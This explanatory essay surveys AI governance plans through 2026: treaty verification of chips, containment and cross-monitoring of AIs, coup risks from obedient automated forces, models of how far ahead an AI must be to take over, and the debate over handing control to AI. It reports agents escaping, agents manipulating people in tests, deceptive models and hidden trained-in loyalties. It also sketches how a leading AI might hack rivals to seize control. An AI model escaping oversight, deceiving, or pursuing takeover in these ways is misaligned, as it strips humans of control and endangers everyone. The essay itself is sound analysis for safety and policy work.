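The checks focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, since the most advanced AI can't do without it. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of Plan A, describes the procedure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies can design or manufacture the best AI chips, and the two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Plan A estimates that officials would find 98.5% of the chips,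 and that a government hiding the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

The monitoring equipment isn't finished yet. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare, and Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and later equipment to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. *If you can't trust, then verify* points out that the United States and Russia verified nuclear agreements for decades without trusting each other, but stresses that many parts of AI verification need extensive work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two early trials. Amodo is building a pilot system that records a server's network traffic and repeats some of its computations to check whether the server did what its owner declared.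 Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring devices and publish the results, including failures.

Rules are also easier to enforce in data centres than on mobile devices. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers many kinds of AI agreement verifiable but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons. An army might let foreign inspectors watch a server warehouse but is much less likely to let them take apart its drones.

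Plan A also makes AI research public. AI companies would publish "everything but the model weights", Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* (2026), though conversations with customers would stay private. Outsiders could then check a company's safety work, and no company could get ahead by keeping a better method secret. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader objected that somebody might publish a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and monitoring large data centres would then achieve little. Another reader answered that most improvements in methods only help people who have a great deal of computing power. The treaty also lets governments ban companies from using methods they consider too dangerous, but a ban would do little to stop someone who has read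 the published method and has an unregistered computer.

### Limits on robots and a pause for AIs

By the early 2030s, AIs and robots could make the economy grow fast enough to threaten the treaty. If American output grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would grow ninefold within a decade. The two countries therefore agree to keep AI-run industry in special economic zones under joint monitoring, and to at most quadruple their stocks of robots and chips each year.

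Peter McCluskey, an investor who largely endorses Plan A, quotes its figures in Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026). The plan would allow the United States 80 million robots in 2032 and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. A robot permit costs around $200,000. If the limit quadrupled to 80 million in one year and the government sold all 60 million new permits at that price, it would raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for every American.

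People need this income because few of them still have jobs. In the interview with Rodriguez, the share of Americans in paid work falls to 8% by 2036 or 2037. Permit sales pay for a "citizen's dividend", which McCluskey puts at $45,000 a year in 2032, but Alexander has it start at $25,000 in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035. On these figures, humans keep a large share of the new wealth, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them as workers or taxpayers.

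According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a shortage of high-precision gears limits the production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Building 80 million at that rate would take 160 years. Epoch expects the limit to rise, and not every robot is humanoid, but the cap of 80 million robots in 2032 will not restrain anyone unless many more factories are built to make the parts.

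McCluskey thinks the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. China would object to a limit of equal numbers of robots per person, which would reduce its lead, and the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. He would leave the cap out of the main treaty and add it a year or two later.

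Around 2035 the countries almost entirely stop making AIs more capable. By then AIs match the best human experts at nearly every task, and the plan is to have millions or billions of them work on alignment without anyone having to trust them fully. They stay in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying one AI's weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices at the door. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report suspicious behaviour to humans. Teams of humans and deliberately misaligned AIs keep testing the defences. If an AI escapes, people offer to trade with it before they treat it as an enemy.

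McCluskey isn't sure that the AIs of 2035 would keep such a bargain, or that an AI would have enough continuity for its promise to mean anything. In the scenario, people can't reliably tell whether an AI is lying until 2037. He puts the chance that lie detection will work in time at about 70%, and adds that it wouldn't expose an AI that sincerely but wrongly believes it is aligned.

In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares doubts that the plan's alignment work would succeed. He predicts that humans and AIs working together would probably settle on wrong answers, and that people would continue when they should stop. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He also thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt AI development altogether. Plan A describes such a halt, called Plan S, as a serious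 option, but raises the concern that people would abandon it sooner than a slowdown that makes them rich.

They would not make the slowdown last much longer than a decade, for a similar reason. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons lost Russia's participation in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted little more than two years. Better chips and methods would also make it easier to train a dangerous AI in secret. So the plan has the AIs take final control of the most dangerous decisions around 2040, though whether they should is a separate dispute. Kokotajlo accepts that alignment may not be ready by then, in which case the pause can continue. He puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

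### If the treaty breaks down

The plan holds back the methods that make AIs more capable but lets the stock of chips grow. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. If the treaty fails, whoever restarts the race will have far more computing power than anyone had when it began.

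By the scenario's figures, the world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and by 2040 it has another 100 times as much. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make AIs improve themselves about five times as fast. After n such increases the speed-up is

5ⁿ

which is 25 in 2033 (n = 2) and about 600 in 2040 (n = 4). A burst of self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. A cheat could also start using all the published methods that governments had banned, which would give it an immediate lead.

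Plan A defends against this with *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country breaks the treaty, the other withholds the messages and destroys the violator's data centres. A critic whom Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this.

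Unlike in *Superintelligence Strategy*, governments here deliberately make themselves vulnerable and agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. Davidson still sees problems with detection, speed and willingness. If the race takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation may be too late, particularly if the cheater has used millions of AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheater could also disable the remote switches secretly and send troops to guard its data centres.

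He worries most about whether the injured side would be willing to attack. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here the treaty depends on the injured side attacking, and the same fear gives it a reason not to. If the United States cheats, China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. The exchange would also leave China relatively weaker. Under the plan, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but each country also keeps its pre-treaty chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the American store is ten times as large.

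Davidson suggests that people could program highly reliable AIs to bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm or anyone who hacked the AIs could then destroy most of the economy.

He leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let methods improve slowly. One of Plan A's authors counts a version of this among about five plans that can compete with theirs. The opposite plan leaves less for a cheat to exploit, and governments could switch to building more chips later, whereas destroying existing chips would be very hard. But better methods leak more easily than chips, and they may produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read. Hidden chips would also matter more, because the untraced 1.5% would remain 1.5% of the world's stock, whereas under Plan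 A's growth it would shrink to about 0.015% by 2033.

McCluskey replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. If researchers know much more about alignment in 2037 than in 2030, a faster race could still be safer. The AIs and people in such a race also might not go as fast as they could.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a treaty. A treaty has an even chance of holding, which lowers the risk to 5%, and an even chance of breaking down and leading to a very fast race, which raises it to 40%. The overall risk with a treaty is then 22.5%, so the treaty makes things worse. If better knowledge of alignment reduces the risk of the fast race to 15%, the overall risk is 10% and the treaty makes no difference. But if the risk without a treaty is 50%, as many of Plan A's supporters might think, the treaty greatly reduces it in either case. Davidson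 also concedes this for very pessimistic readers, and on balance he is sympathetic to Plan A.

### What AIs have done for defenders

Both plans assume that AIs will help people guard computers and watch other AIs. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence about how well AIs do this.

The best results come from mathematical proof. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it found in the code. A computer can check each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. People had written such proofs before, but the one for seL4, the small operating-system core in Miller, Peterson and Duettmann's proposal, took 20 person-years.

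Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search a program for flaws, but if a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, even a more capable attacker gains nothing by searching for them. However, the proof covers only the properties its author chose to state, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software that banks, hospitals and data centres run on.

Most software has no such proof, so its users depend on someone finding and quickly repairing its flaws. In October 2026, security researchers used AIs to examine PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) recounts that word leaked before the fixes were released, and people feared that attackers with AIs would act faster than those repairing the flaws. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days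 after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass attack.

The defence held that time, but for several days it depended on attackers being slow. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects longer delays in power grids and water systems, where operators may leave known flaws in place for years because they can't interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software has closed. If a fix reaches 99% of a million vulnerable machines within a week, an attacker who needs only one still has 10,000 to choose from. AIs that find flaws faster don't shorten these delays unless people also let them install and test the repairs.

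Companies have found it harder to watch their own AIs. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that OpenAI gave a partial public account of its escaped agents only at the end of July 2026, more than two months after the first escapes, and that outside investigators showed in August that the situation had been much worse than OpenAI first implied. In July, Anthropic's agents manipulated people during a test of their hacking abilities. A government that relies on companies to report such events might accept a two-month delay with the agents of 2026, but it could not if AIs were able to improve themselves dangerously within two weeks.

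In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This is a serious problem for Plan A, which relies partly on humans and AIs watching AI experts as capable as the best people. The plan expects AIs to keep writing out their reasoning in words that monitors can read, because companies that are no longer racing don't need a faster but unreadable alternative. Without a treaty, companies still have an incentive to adopt that alternative, so the oversight that would make governments confident enough to sign one may get worse while they negotiate.

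### Police that can't refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an automated force would remove this check on power. It would also remove the honest police on whom Byrnes thinks the law depends.

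Suppose a coup needs the help of 30 units, and each human commander independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The coup then succeeds about 21% of the time. If copies of one obedient model run all 30 units, they in effect make a single decision. Even if the model also has a 5% chance of refusing, the coup succeeds 95% of the time.

Kokotajlo compares AI with nuclear weapons to explain why this danger is new. A president can't easily become a dictator by threatening to bomb the country's own cities, because nuclear weapons are little use in domestic politics. A superintelligent AI would help with winning arguments and elections as well as controlling crowds. The AI Futures Project warns that even if a company's AIs are perfectly aligned with its leaders, a few people could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Those people could then seize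 resources themselves, even if no AI did so on its own.

The most direct remedy is to build AIs that put the law above their commander, one of the measures in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A police drone would refuse to arrest opposition politicians without a warrant, whoever gave the order. It would only need to check whether a court had approved the arrest, not judge the president's character. And it would only have to decline the order, which is much safer than overthrowing leaders it considers lawless.

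Some cases would remain difficult, such as a president who first replaces the judges or persuades a frightened legislature to suspend elections by a lawful vote. A rule against helping anyone take unconstitutional power would cover more of these cases than a rule to obey the law, but it would require the drone to interpret the constitution when courts and politicians disagree. If all of an army's AIs ran on the same model, an enemy could also paralyse the entire army with one forged court order.

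Someone able to retrain the AIs could delete the rule. An engineer might also train in a secret loyalty that an AI acts on only when it receives a particular signal. Plan A would make companies publish exactly which values they put into their AIs, so that outsiders could look for such loyalties. Publication helps less if a small group alters the model afterwards, so Forethought also wanted security strict enough to restrain senior executives, and oversight by several branches of government. For military AIs, these checks face the obstacle that Harack describes, because governments will least want outsiders to examine the systems whose loyalty matters most.

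Buying from several independent suppliers would limit the damage. If three companies each provide a third of an army's drones, a plotter who has corrupted one company commands a third of the force and faces the other two-thirds. The suppliers would need separate staff and training methods, or their drones might share the same hidden flaw. A government might also take over the companies, leaving one owner instead of several. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government that really believed in superintelligence would do this, and pointed out that American law offers ways to do it.

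A country could also keep enough humans in its police and army to stop a coup, but people react slowly. A country that requires a human decision before each shot may lose to one that doesn't. It could leave decisions to humans at home, where an arrest can usually wait for an officer, and keep fully automated weapons at its borders. Soldiers would still need some way to stop those weapons from being used inside the country.

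In the Plan A scenario, humans have the last word over the treaty for about eleven years, then give up their veto around 2040, when governments put AIs in control of the nuclear missiles. The AIs would refuse to obey a leader who tried to launch the missiles or stage a coup, but presidents and parliaments still make ordinary policy.

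## 2026: Whether one AI could take control, and whether it should

A steward AI would control far more than the nuclear missiles that Plan A entrusts to AIs. To gain that control, it would need a lead that no rival or alliance of rivals could close in time. By 2026 AIs were helping to build their own successors, which gave some evidence of how large a lead one developer might gain.

### How long a lead has to be

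An AI that improves itself leaves its rivals behind only if its capability doubles in much less time than the rivals are behind. If capability doubles every T months, and the nearest rival follows the same path L months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every three months, a one-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable as its rival, a three-month lead twice as capable, and a twelve-month lead 16 times as capable. If capability doubled every month, a twelve-month lead would make the leader about 4,000 times as capable.

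The factor stays constant as long as both sides keep doubling at the same rate. It grows if doublings come faster and faster, as in Bostrom's equations, and shrinks if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Early writers, including Yudkowsky, thought a doubling might take hours or seconds, because processors perform billions of operations a second. Large language models turned out to be much slower. They write at most a few thousand tokens a second, and training a successor has commonly taken three to six months. A developer with a six-month lead could therefore train only one or two new generations before its rival reached the same starting point. Returns also seem to be diminishing, since each further reduction in a model's errors has required a multiple of the resources used for the previous one.

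But an AI could rewrite the software around its model in hours, without new training. An AI that learned from experience, as people do, might not need a successor.

The leader must also use its lead to take control before its rivals improve. Its fastest route is probably to hack the computers on which rivals train their AIs, and either delete everything or plant small faults that nobody notices. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare, and the defenders would have AIs nearly as good as the attacker. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long if rivals are only months behind.

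Those rivals can also combine. An AI with a factor of 1.26 would beat any one of four equal rivals but has less than a third of their combined strength. An AI with a factor of 16 has four times their combined strength. Even adding the rivals' strengths together overstates what they can do as an alliance, because sixteen mediocre chess players working together don't play as well as a grandmaster.

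Good computer security and close competition make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, but they also make it harder for an aligned AI to stop misaligned rivals. This gives people who want a steward a reason to prefer one project far ahead, and people who fear a singleton a reason to prefer several close together.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research

Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data for about 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's models had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous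 two.

METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

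That range makes a large difference to the lead. Suppose two companies start level, with capability doubling every six months, and only one of them speeds up. These are the results after a year:

| Speed-up at one company | Its advantage after a year |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 times as capable |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times as capable |
| 2 times | 4 times as capable |
| 2.9 times | 14 times as capable |

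After a second year at 2.9 times the old pace, the advantage would be nearly 200. The calculation treats progress on benchmarks as progress in everything, although METR warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade. An AI could improve quickly at such tasks without becoming much better at, say, holding an alliance together.

The other company would probably speed up too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of the company's models, found no significant speedup in AI research as a whole. AIs were automating parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

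About seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AIs that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This is compatible with the October finding if AIs do much of the work but other steps still limit the overall speed. For example, if writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only 1.25 times as fast.

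In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR found that AIs could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could soon change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

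Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. That made commercial sense, but the same evidence would help rivals and governments see whether one developer was pulling away. For now, the evidence supports an acceleration at one company much better than it supports a coming decisive strategic advantage. For such an advantage, a doubled pace would have to persist, and rivals would have to miss out on most of the acceleration.

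### A race between attack and defence

In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure the contest in time instead of capability. The first powerful AI plans an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second plans a defence. A is the time the attack takes, D the time the defence takes, and L the second AI's delay. The attacker wins if

A < L + D

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes three, and the second AI is 15 days behind. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, and both AIs survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind, the defence isn't ready until day 63, long after the attack.

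Nobody will know these times exactly. If the standard deviation is three days for both the 15-day delay and the 30-day attack, and one day for the three-day defence, the attacker has about a 0.3% chance of winning. If the delay is 30 days instead, that chance rises to about 75%.

The formula leaves out how long each AI takes to become powerful, because both go through the same process and the delay between them stays the same. This conflicts with Bostrom's view that the shape of the process matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a different answer partly because they assume that a finished defence always works. An attacker sixteen times as capable as its victim might get past that defence, and then the capability gap would matter again.

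They tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, based on computer security research. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds and repairs 95, the chance rises to 95%. Defence therefore improves most when somebody pays for a nearly complete search before the attacker appears.

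An AI that could win still has to decide whether an attempt is worthwhile. In the model, success is far better for the leading AI than coexistence, and failure is only slightly worse. The leading AI therefore usually attacks unless failure brings a heavy penalty, such as the loss of valuable trade.

The leading AI's calculation changes if it doesn't know that it is ahead. Take the 30-day attack, the three-day defence and a 60-day gap, and suppose an AI thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Its attack would come far too late if it is behind, so its overall chance of success is at most 50%. It also faces a considerable risk of an attack from the real leader, which makes defence more attractive.

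More rivals strengthen this effect because the attacker has to beat all of them. If it has an independent 80% chance of beating each of four rivals, its chance of beating all four is 41%, and dividing its forces among four attacks would lower that further.

On this account, secrecy about who leads could keep the peace. Goldstein's later work on war suggests the opposite, because opponents who disagree about their strength have trouble agreeing on a settlement. The conclusions differ because AIs in the earlier model can't make deals and trust each other to keep them, so information mostly helps the leader recognise its chance. If they can make such deals, as the AIs do in the story of Consensus-1, information helps them agree on terms. Plan A's open research would shorten the delay between rivals in either case, but would also make it easier to see who is ahead.

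Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many powerful AIs to one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI takes control, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a thousand survive, about a hundred should be aligned, and they could bargain on humanity's behalf or join a larger alliance. As with monitoring AIs, this assumes that the thousand don't all share the same fault. Humans could also die in a war between AIs that weren't hostile to them.

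More AI projects would narrow the gap between the leading project and the runner-up, but they would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build AIs that could take control, or to find and disable dangerous ones.

### An AI with reason to fear its successor

Self-improvement may also be dangerous for the AI that attempts it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) considers an AI that wants paperclips and lives in an economy where the strong can take whatever the weak own. The AI starts with no power, and Gans assumes that it can gain some only by switching on a second AI that specialises in acquiring power.

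The second AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and would use any resources it could take to gain more power, so it would have no reason to spare the paperclip maker's metal. The paperclip maker faces the same problem with the second AI that humans face with the paperclip maker. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maker will foresee this and leave the second AI switched off.

The AI could still build other AIs that specialise in research, because it can withhold resources from an assistant with no power of its own. Without a power-seeking successor, it would have to get its metal through trade. Gans concludes that the AI's existence couldn't make humans worse off, but this is too strong, because a trading AI can still bid up the price of land that people need.

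Gans doubts that it would work to give the successor the goal of collecting resources for the paperclip maker and then switching itself off. As long as the successor thinks its owner might need more power, it has a reason to stay on and keep accumulating resources.

An AI willing to gamble might take the risk anyway. Suppose the paperclip maker can get 10 units of metal by trade, while a loyal successor would bring it all 1,000 units in the world and a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. If the AI cares only about the average amount of metal it would get, it will switch the successor on when the chance of loyalty exceeds 1%. Gans's result holds only if that chance is close to zero or the AI is very cautious.

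Gans's argument also fails, as he acknowledges, if an AI can make itself more powerful without becoming a different agent with different goals. He says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. Competition could also weaken the argument, because an AI that expects a rival to build a power-seeking successor gains little by refusing to build its own. And in 2026, companies usually decided whether to train a new model.

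If alignment research finds a reliable way to pass goals from one AI to the next, it would help people build a trustworthy steward, but a misaligned AI could use the same method on its own successors. That AI would then lose its best reason for restraint, which is the risk that its successors won't share its goals.

### Evidence about the winner's values

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

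The tests found a problem and the company gave up a launch because of it, which is encouraging. It is harder to know how much to trust a model that passes. Suppose a test passes every aligned model and catches 90% of misaligned ones. The share of passing models that are misaligned is then about 9% if half of all candidates are misaligned, and about 47% if nine in ten are. A company that discovers it has passed a misaligned model can withdraw it if it is an ordinary model, but nobody could withdraw a steward with final control. Karnofsky's King Lear problem applies too, because the tests take place while people still hold the power.

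AIs might help make the candidates better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic and reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

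The agents could measure each of the ten failures, so they could try a method, check the score and try again. A steward's builders would also need to find failures that nobody had a way to measure, and to decide which research deserved their limited time. AIs have been much worse at that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research ideas. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

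With 92 pairs, random guessing would match or beat that model's score about one time in 25. Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that in a November rerun, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

The experts could be wrong about some of the proposals, in which case a model with unusual but good taste would get a low score. But a team that wanted AIs to direct its alignment research would need some reason to think its model had such taste. The results so far fit Christiano's worry that machine learning would be much better at goals people can measure than at goals they can't. They support using AIs to repair known faults under human direction, but give little reason to think that AIs could soon certify a steward's values.

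### The handover dispute of November 2026

The argument over whether AIs should ever rule became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. The article reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

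Alexandr Wang, Hendrycks's co-author on *Superintelligence Strategy* and by then Meta's head of AI, said humans should stay in charge, as did Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Neither named Anthropic, which said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

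A handover is easiest to justify for single decisions. If an AI chooses drug doses better than any doctor, patients will die when a hospital insists that doctors choose. Amodei's distinction allows the hospital to let the AI choose, because the hospital sets the aim, can compare its results with other hospitals', and can go back to its doctors.

The distinction is harder to apply when there are many such tasks. A city might let AIs assess benefit claims, then issue building permits, then draft the budget. It could reverse any one of these decisions. But after twenty years of gradual disempowerment, it might have no officials who know how to do the work, even though nobody voted for a handover. So a limit on handing over government has to ensure that people remain able to take back each task.

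Opponents of a handover have to accept risks too. People may start a war that a wise AI in control would have prevented, and humans who keep control of powerful AIs can use them against other humans. Wang and Altman also run, or help run, companies that compete with Anthropic, and a company has more power if its leaders keep the final say over its AIs. Their motives don't weaken the argument for human control, but "humans in charge" can mean a whole electorate or a handful of executives.

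Microsoft had already drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

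An AI that followed this code could not be a steward, because the people able to shut it down would hold final control. It could still serve a dictator who could shut it down, unless its rules also required it to refuse unlawful orders. It could meet both requirements by refusing an unlawful order and then letting its commander shut it down.

Such a code binds only the company that adopts it. If another developer built an AI that sought control and had a long enough lead, Microsoft's obedient models would be useful only as part of the defence.

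### Who would choose a steward's values, and for how long

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how power might be handed over without anyone planning a world government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The first project to build it must choose a constitution for the AI. The most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decision wherever the constitution is unclear or needs changing. If the AI then improved so quickly that nobody could keep the project in check, the board would in effect govern the world.

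Using coherent extrapolated volition would leave the board fewer moral questions to answer, but it would still have to choose that procedure and could choose another.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government has far more force and could take over the project. If a single state ran the project, other countries might threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment, until it shared the model's weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten, so it might be more likely to end up ruling.

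The essay still leans towards a coalition of democratic governments. A company's AI might by default answer to its chief executive, who could outwit the board or ignore it. Within a coalition, the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. These conclusions are weakly held, cover one scenario, and leave out many other reasons for and against such a project.

A coalition of democracies would leave most people on Earth without a vote. Forethought argues that the largest gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Expanding representation from one person to 100 million is a 100-million-fold increase, while expanding it from there to all eight billion is only an 80-fold increase. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept a global democracy. The argument about numbers depends on treating each new voter as mattering less than the one before, which someone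 outside the coalition might reasonably reject.

The coalition could not simply allocate votes by population. Suppose two countries each have 100 million citizens, and one of them grants votes to digital minds. If its total number of voters then doubles every month, it will have 99.98% of the votes after a year. Giving each country one vote would avoid this, but in about a hundred small countries, each citizen would have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. Forethought proposes fixed voting shares weighted towards larger countries, and admits that these could become very unfair as populations changed.

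Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it wouldn't violate their sovereignty. Without these, a country that saw a world government forming might steal the weights, neglect safety in a race to catch up, or attack. The assurances are harder to provide than the benefits, because someone with a decisive strategic advantage can break any promise without punishment. Goldstein found the same difficulty in bargains between humans and increasingly powerful AIs.

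Because nobody knows how to design a good world government, Forethought wants the first arrangement to be temporary. Members would sign a binding agreement to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the members of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, once did. By then they would have had more time to think and much better AI to help them.

This proposal concerns the people who govern an AI project and is much harder to apply to a steward. A constitution could state that the steward's authority ends after five years unless the members renew it. But if the steward controls the armies and data centres, no one can force it to step down, as with Goertzel's Nanny. If the members can instead switch it off, they still hold final control, and the AI is a powerful assistant with a fixed term.

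The second arrangement is safer, and the members could make it stricter. For example, the AI's chips might run only while at least five of nine governments renewed their digital keys each year. If the AI served them badly, they could let the keys expire. But after five years the AI might also run their hospitals and power grids, and be far better than any politician at arguing for renewal. The governments would need to keep other ways of running those services, and practise using them, before the first term ended.
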